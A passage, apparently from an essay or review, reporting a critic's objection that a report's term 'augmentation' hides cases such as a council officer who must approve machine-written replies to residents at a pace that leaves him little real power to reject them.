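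Grigera also questions the word "augmentation", which the report uses well over a hundred times for AI that helps workers without replacing them. An architect who tests designs with AI has more discretion than before, while a council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves machine-written ones has less. Formally, the officer is in the same position as Nadia with a default, since he can reject any draft. But if his employer expects him to approve fifty an hour, he can't reject many and keep his job.
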